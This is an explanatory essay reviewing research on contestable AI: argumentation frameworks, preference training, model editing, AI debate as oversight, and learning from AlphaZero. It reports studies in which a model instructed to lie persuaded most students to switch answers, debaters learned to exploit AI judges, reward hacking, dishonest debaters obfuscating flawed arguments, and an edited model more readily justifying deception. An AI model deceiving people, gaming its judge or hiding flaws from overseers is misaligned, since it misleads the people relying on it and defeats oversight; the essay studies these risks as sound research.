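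Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, presents rival hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one option. The hope is that people will weigh the hypotheses rather than simply accept or dismiss advice. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes argumentation as the formal basis for this approach. In the paper's illustration, symptoms such as cough and fever support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5, which a formula adjusts for support and attack. Antivirals and antibiotics both end at 0.40 and a bronchodilator at 0.31, so the doctor still has to decide between the two tied treatments.

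Yin and colleagues list principles that a ranking should satisfy. For instance, new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and hypotheses with the same evidence should rank equally. Several existing formulas satisfy these two principles, but it is unclear whether they satisfy a third, that small changes in the weights should not reorder the ranking. In the example, slightly changing the fever's weight might break the tie.

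*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people's decisions under the two designs in an experiment where 290 participants looked for themes in text. It measured how well they could detect a theme separately from how readily they answered yes, since two people can be equally accurate while making opposite kinds of mistake.

### What networks learn from people's corrections

Companies already use people's judgements to correct language models, mostly through preference training. People compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. A common method first trains a second model to give each answer a score, *r*, so that

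probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

It then trains the language model to earn high scores. Suppose an official prefers letter A to letter B because B cites the applicant's postcode. If A is also shorter, a scoring model that rewards short letters fits this comparison just as well as one that penalises citing postcodes, because the training data record only the official's choice and not the reason for it. More comparisons would help if they included short letters that cite postcodes and long ones that do not.

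The official could also explain the objection to a chatbot, which might take it into account for the rest of the conversation. But *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a correction in a prompt isn't guaranteed to have the intended effect. The correction also leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user gets the uncorrected model.

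Model editing corrects a particular fact by changing a model's weights directly. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used a method called ROME to make ten such edits to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. After an edit involving Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model often brought up Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change, so the developers of an edited model could easily miss such effects.

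*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of updating five small language models with 283 recent findings about cancer treatments. Continued training on the new findings raised accuracy by 49 percentage points on the original questions, 36 on reworded ones and 19 when the question named the two treatments in reverse order. The training barely helped when the models had to recommend a treatment, which is when a doctor would need the finding. As the models received further updates, accuracy on earlier ones fell by 20 to 30 points. Methods that edited selected weights lowered performance on some open-ended comparisons by as much as 59 points. Preference training added facts less effectively than ordinary continued training.

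The models scored roughly 20 to 50 points higher across question types when the researchers put the right evidence in the prompt, without any change to the weights. In practice, software has to find that evidence first, and a simple search method had the right document among its top three results only about 40% of the time.

Side effects may be avoidable. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of edits with two older methods badly damaged general abilities, while its own method preserved nearly all of them after 10,000 edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no observable loss of general ability in a different type of language model. But both papers used standard tests of skills such as recognising sentiment, and these tests might also have missed the drift towards Albania.

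Explanatory interactive learning uses the person's reason as well as the right answer. In one version, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, the person marks inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × (sensitivity of the output to the marked inputs)²

A much simpler model shows how a radiologist could correct the chest X-ray network that relied partly on the word "portable". The model predicts disease as w1 × shadow on the lung + w2 × "portable", and in its training images the two features are always either both present or both absent. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly, so training on the data alone could settle on either feature or a mix of both. If a radiologist marks "portable" as irrelevant, training adds a penalty of λ × w2², which is lowest when w2 is 0, so all the weight goes to the shadow.

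The radiologist still has to notice the wrong reason and be able to point to it in the input. Marking a printed word on an image is easy, but no single word in a job history stands for the assumption that parental leave means unsteady work. FIND, a system that Leofante and colleagues describe, instead lets users change the network itself. It shows them word clouds associated with units of a text classifier, lets them switch off units that seem to rely on the wrong words, and retrains the rest. This reduced bias, but it depends on people being able to interpret the units.

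People also give reasons by comparing cases, as lawyers do when they distinguish a precedent. *Talking Back* (2025) considers a system that challenges users who give different labels to similar examples. A user might answer that some property is much larger in the first example than in the second. Splitting this answer into a separate reason for each example would leave out the fact that the two examples are otherwise alike.

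### Can argument systems handle raw data?

The phone assistant can reason about meetings because a developer gave it the concept and access to a calendar. Nobody can write comparable rules about the pixels of a scan. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) found in *Argumentation and Machine Learning* that most experiments combining the two fields used small, basic datasets, often tables. They also criticise the lack of working software and user studies. Deep networks do far better on images and free text, but Michael notes that their intermediate concepts need not match people's, which makes the networks hard to argue with.

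Michael proposes a hybrid system that uses a network to recognise basic concepts, such as whether a bean is wrinkled, and a set of rules to reason about them. A person can dispute the rules, but the judgement that the bean is wrinkled still comes from the network. The rules can also supply training signals for the network, but using these signals again requires changing shared weights.

Language models offer another route, because they can write arguments about almost any text. Freedman and colleagues had a model produce one argument for and one against a claim and rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. In some versions it also produced arguments about those arguments. A fixed formula then calculates the strength of the claim. With one argument on each side, it is

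base + (1 − base) × (support − attack), if the support is stronger

base − base × (attack − support), if the attack is stronger

where the base is the claim's strength before any arguments. The system accepts claims that end above 0.5.

Suppose the claim that an applicant has steady work starts with a base score of 0.5. Her ten years with one employer support it with a strength of 0.6, and her career break attacks it with a strength of 0.9. The result is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the system rejects the claim. If a reviewer accepts that the break was parental leave and lowers the attack to 0.5, the result becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the system accepts the claim. Freedman and colleagues prove that weakening an argument against a claim can never make the claim weaker, but it may not change the decision. If the reviewer lowered the attack only to 0.7, the result would be 0.45, and the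 system would still reject the claim.

They compared the method with chain-of-thought prompting on sets of 500 true and false claims. These are the shares of correct answers when the model gave one argument on each side:

| Claims and model | Chain of thought | Arguments, base set by the model | Arguments, base fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 81% | 74% |
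| Multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The method is nearly as accurate as chain of thought when the model also rates the claim itself, but that rating is a number with no supporting argument. When the answer depends on the arguments alone, accuracy falls by seven to nine points. These models are now old, and stronger ones might write better arguments, but on this evidence much of the accuracy came from the rating, which a person cannot dispute with reasons.

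The strength assigned to each argument has the same problem. The formula is open, but nobody can follow why the model gave the career break a strength of 0.9. If it would have given 0.7 for an applicant of another religion, the score would be biased even though the arguments would look the same.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that reduces this risk by having the model write and rate the arguments before it receives any case. ArgEval draws the arguments from four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on the patient's age. When a patient's description arrives, a language model extracts the relevant facts, software removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, and the formula scores each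 of nine treatments. The patient's religion could affect the result only through a written condition or a mistake in extracting the facts.

Since all patients share the same arguments, one objection can also improve later decisions. Dejl and colleagues examined a case in which the system ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. It gave too little weight to arguments that a shorter course of radiotherapy suits elderly patients, and it did not account for the tumour's location in the thalamus, deep in the brain, which makes surgery unsuitable. They adjusted the arguments' strengths and clarified two descriptions. Across all 360 test patients, the share of scores that matched the reference recommendations rose from 80% to 88%, about the same as when the language model scored the treatments directly.

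The test favoured this kind of correction. Before any correction, different settings of ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the reference recommendations, and the researchers deliberately chose a version with moderate performance. They built the patients from every combination of five characteristics, so a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus. The reference recommendations came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. A mistaken objection would also affect every patient it applied to, so a hospital would need to test each change on other cases before accepting it.

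*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the guarantees of such systems hold only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. A doctor can notice a false argument on the screen, but must already know the guidelines well to notice that the language model left one out.

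## Experiments on debate and on people learning from AI

Debate is a method of overseeing AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or another model, chooses between them. If one system leaves out an important argument, the other could point it out. The judge does not need to understand either system's weights, so debate might let people use opaque models safely, provided that the judge usually chooses the true answer.

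### One persuasive adviser

People who hear from only one model are easy to mislead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked 123 students two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's answer, and 79% of students switched. They switched 82% of the time when the model's answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the question each student felt least sure about as the fifth, so firmly held beliefs would probably have been harder to change.

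These students learned the correct answer after each conversation, which made them more careful. A model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. Without such feedback, people followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. People who ask a model questions they cannot answer themselves usually get no such feedback.

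### How debate is supposed to work

IBM built an early debating machine, Project Debater, to compete with people. According to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, it searched millions of stored newspaper articles and Wikipedia entries for 15 minutes before giving a four-minute speech. It won one debate in 2018, but in 2019 it lost to the champion debater Harish Natarajan on whether to subsidise preschools. An audience vote decided the 2019 debate, so the result measured persuasion rather than truth.

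*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest intended to favour the truth. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The system the judge prefers wins, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The debaters follow a single disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to check, rather than going through every argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows that the second number is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits that range again, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After at most seven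 splits, they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a million numbers would need at most 20 splits.

A debate could also test explanations that are hard to verify. Suppose a lender's system gives the explanation that its neural network always refuses people with a missed payment and no home. Checking every combination of the other features may be infeasible, but an opponent needs to find only one such applicant whom the network would approve, and the judge can confirm this exception by running the network once. In theory, a debate with one statement from each side can settle any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that includes finding a network's smallest sufficient reason, and longer debates can settle harder problems. But these results assume perfect debaters, and a false explanation wins the debate if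 the opponent overlooks an exception.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, using as the judge a small network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a dishonest one each committed in advance to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to commit to a digit. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but not change them, whereas debaters who use words can also lie about the evidence. Irving and colleagues also worried that human judges might prefer whatever they already believed.

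### Trials with stories

Early trials with people were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges answered questions about a story and had up to five minutes to consult the text. Those who also read an argument for each of two answers and a reply to each argument, all written by people, chose correctly 72.2% of the time. Judges who saw only short extracts along with the story chose correctly 74.8% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier trial without the replies had also found no benefit.

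The judges in that trial could look for the answer in the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could read the story. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

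Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with one adviser. A dishonest adviser fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was defending a false answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. An opposing system could help a benefits official in the same way by quoting the sentence in a claimant's file that the first system ignored.

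The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points well. It was also bad at defending false answers, which made a single dishonest adviser easier to catch. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later found that debates between language models did help people and weaker models answer questions about a text they could not see, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments.

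Results are less consistent when the debaters can't quote from a text the judge can't see. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped a weaker model score a stronger model's answers only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

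### Correcting mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent trial of whether debate can change people's minds when they start out wrong. The researchers collected 507 judgments from people recruited online who were not experts in the subjects. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and each offered one true and one false statement. For example, people had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest.

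About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Everyone chose a statement, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the adviser. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
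|---|---|---|
| Single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after debate (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence (same groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in accuracy after debate was statistically significant. Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and only 4 switched the other way. The single adviser produced no such improvement, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

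However, guessing between two statements would be right half the time, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the 57.6% accuracy after debate is compatible with guessing. Most of the improvement came from raising accuracy from below 50% to about that level. People who began with a false general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the case against it. The people who questioned a single adviser started at about 51% and had less room to improve. Their final accuracy was about nine points lower than the debate group's, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

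The related questions tested whether people could apply what they had learned elsewhere. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, people might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing, so it is unclear whether the lesson carried over.

Voting gave the best results. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 64.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues formed their groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and the best version gave more weight to confident votes. The votes were individual answers from other parts of the study, so the group results do not independently confirm the benefit of debate. In another part of the study, people discussed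 the question with one another after reading the debate. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

An institution that used debate on parole decisions would need a much higher success rate, or a way to identify the judgments it could trust. Confidence helps a little. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

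### When the judge is another model

People do not have time to judge every debate needed to train a large model, so developers would like weaker models to do most of the judging. In the same study, most AI judges could already answer many of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Other models' accuracy changed little.

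The researchers also instructed AI judges to start with a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when the belief was false. These judges may have been following the instruction rather than holding a belief, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how a model would treat its own mistakes.

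Adding more judges did not reliably help. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than to correct a wrong one (25.8% compared with 17.7% in panels of three). The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so a vote among them is a weaker check than a vote among as many independent judges.

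Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models through debate raised accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 study found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. Learning to fool the judge helps a debater win more often but doesn't make it more accurate, so developers still need to check some answers independently.

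### When nobody can find the flaw

Even an honest, capable debater can lose. In the example with prime numbers, Bob won because he could tell which half contained the false count. But a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, which also arose in earlier experiments with human debaters.

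Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into 1,000 ranges and says none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but he does not know which. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one without a factor, and Alice will appear to be right.

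If Bob said only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge could not tell whether he was right without checking every step, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. An applicant would face the same problem if a language model defended a loan refusal with hundreds of plausible steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They divide that claim in the same way, and at the last step the judge checks a small claim directly.

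Suppose Alice's argument has five claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 80%. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 points when the claim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. Her average gain is

4/5 × 0.2 − 1/5 × 0.8 = 0

Saying that 80% is too high would not help Alice either. Hiding the flaw from Bob gives her no advantage if she cannot find it herself.

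The rules also make it harder to defend some true conclusions, because Bob can doubt many claims slightly. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of a large number of studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study makes the conclusion wrong at most 4% of the time. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

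Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer every question the argument raises. They also prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. A 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the original main theorem, which used a faulty definition of stability. Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of claims in each split, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time.

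The method rejects a true conclusion if every available argument for it is unstable. The researchers regard this as the safer error, which makes sense when deciding whether to trust a model's computer code. It is less clearly safe in a decision about a person. If the true conclusion is that a prisoner can be released, rejecting it keeps that person in prison needlessly.

### A winning argument and the model's own reasons

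In most of these trials, researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Carro's debaters were two copies of the same model arguing for opposite statements, so at least one side's arguments cannot have been the reason for the answer the model itself would have given. Winning shows that an argument persuaded the judge after an opponent had a chance to attack it, but not what the model computed when it reached its own answer.

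This is enough if the judge only needs to know whether an answer is true. But a lender's model that refused a woman a loan because of her religion could still win a debate by pointing to her debts instead.

A debate could deal with this if the question were whether her religion changed the decision. One system could propose a test, such as deleting her religion from the file, and the other could object that her name still reveals it. They could continue until they agreed on a test the judge could run. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only when the evidence the debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie. Here the recorded test results would be that evidence, as the genuine quotations were in the trials with stories.

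### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People can also learn from an opaque system that offers no arguments. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in its network that strong players did not know, and to teach them to people.

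Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the moves it chose from inferior alternatives. To test whether a direction represented a teachable idea, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded ideas that already appeared clearly in human games.

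Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated the remaining ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set, improving by 6 to 42 percentage points. The players had to work out the ideas from examples, because the researchers gave them no explanation in words.

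The study had only four players, a few puzzles each and no control group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the lessons. It still gives more direct evidence about a model's own reasons than a debate does, because the ideas came from the network's activations and helped another network choose the same moves. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters now think about these positions as AlphaZero does, because two different ideas can lead to the same move, just as two points scores with different weights can flag the same prisoner.

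Chess players, unlike most people who make high-stakes decisions, can also test an unfamiliar idea by using it in games, and they have good reason to learn from a program that beats them. Without such tests, a person who learns to predict a model's output may learn its mistakes too. If researchers had used the same method to teach doctors the pneumonia model's pattern about asthma, the doctors would have become better at predicting its risk scores and might have sent asthmatic patients home.
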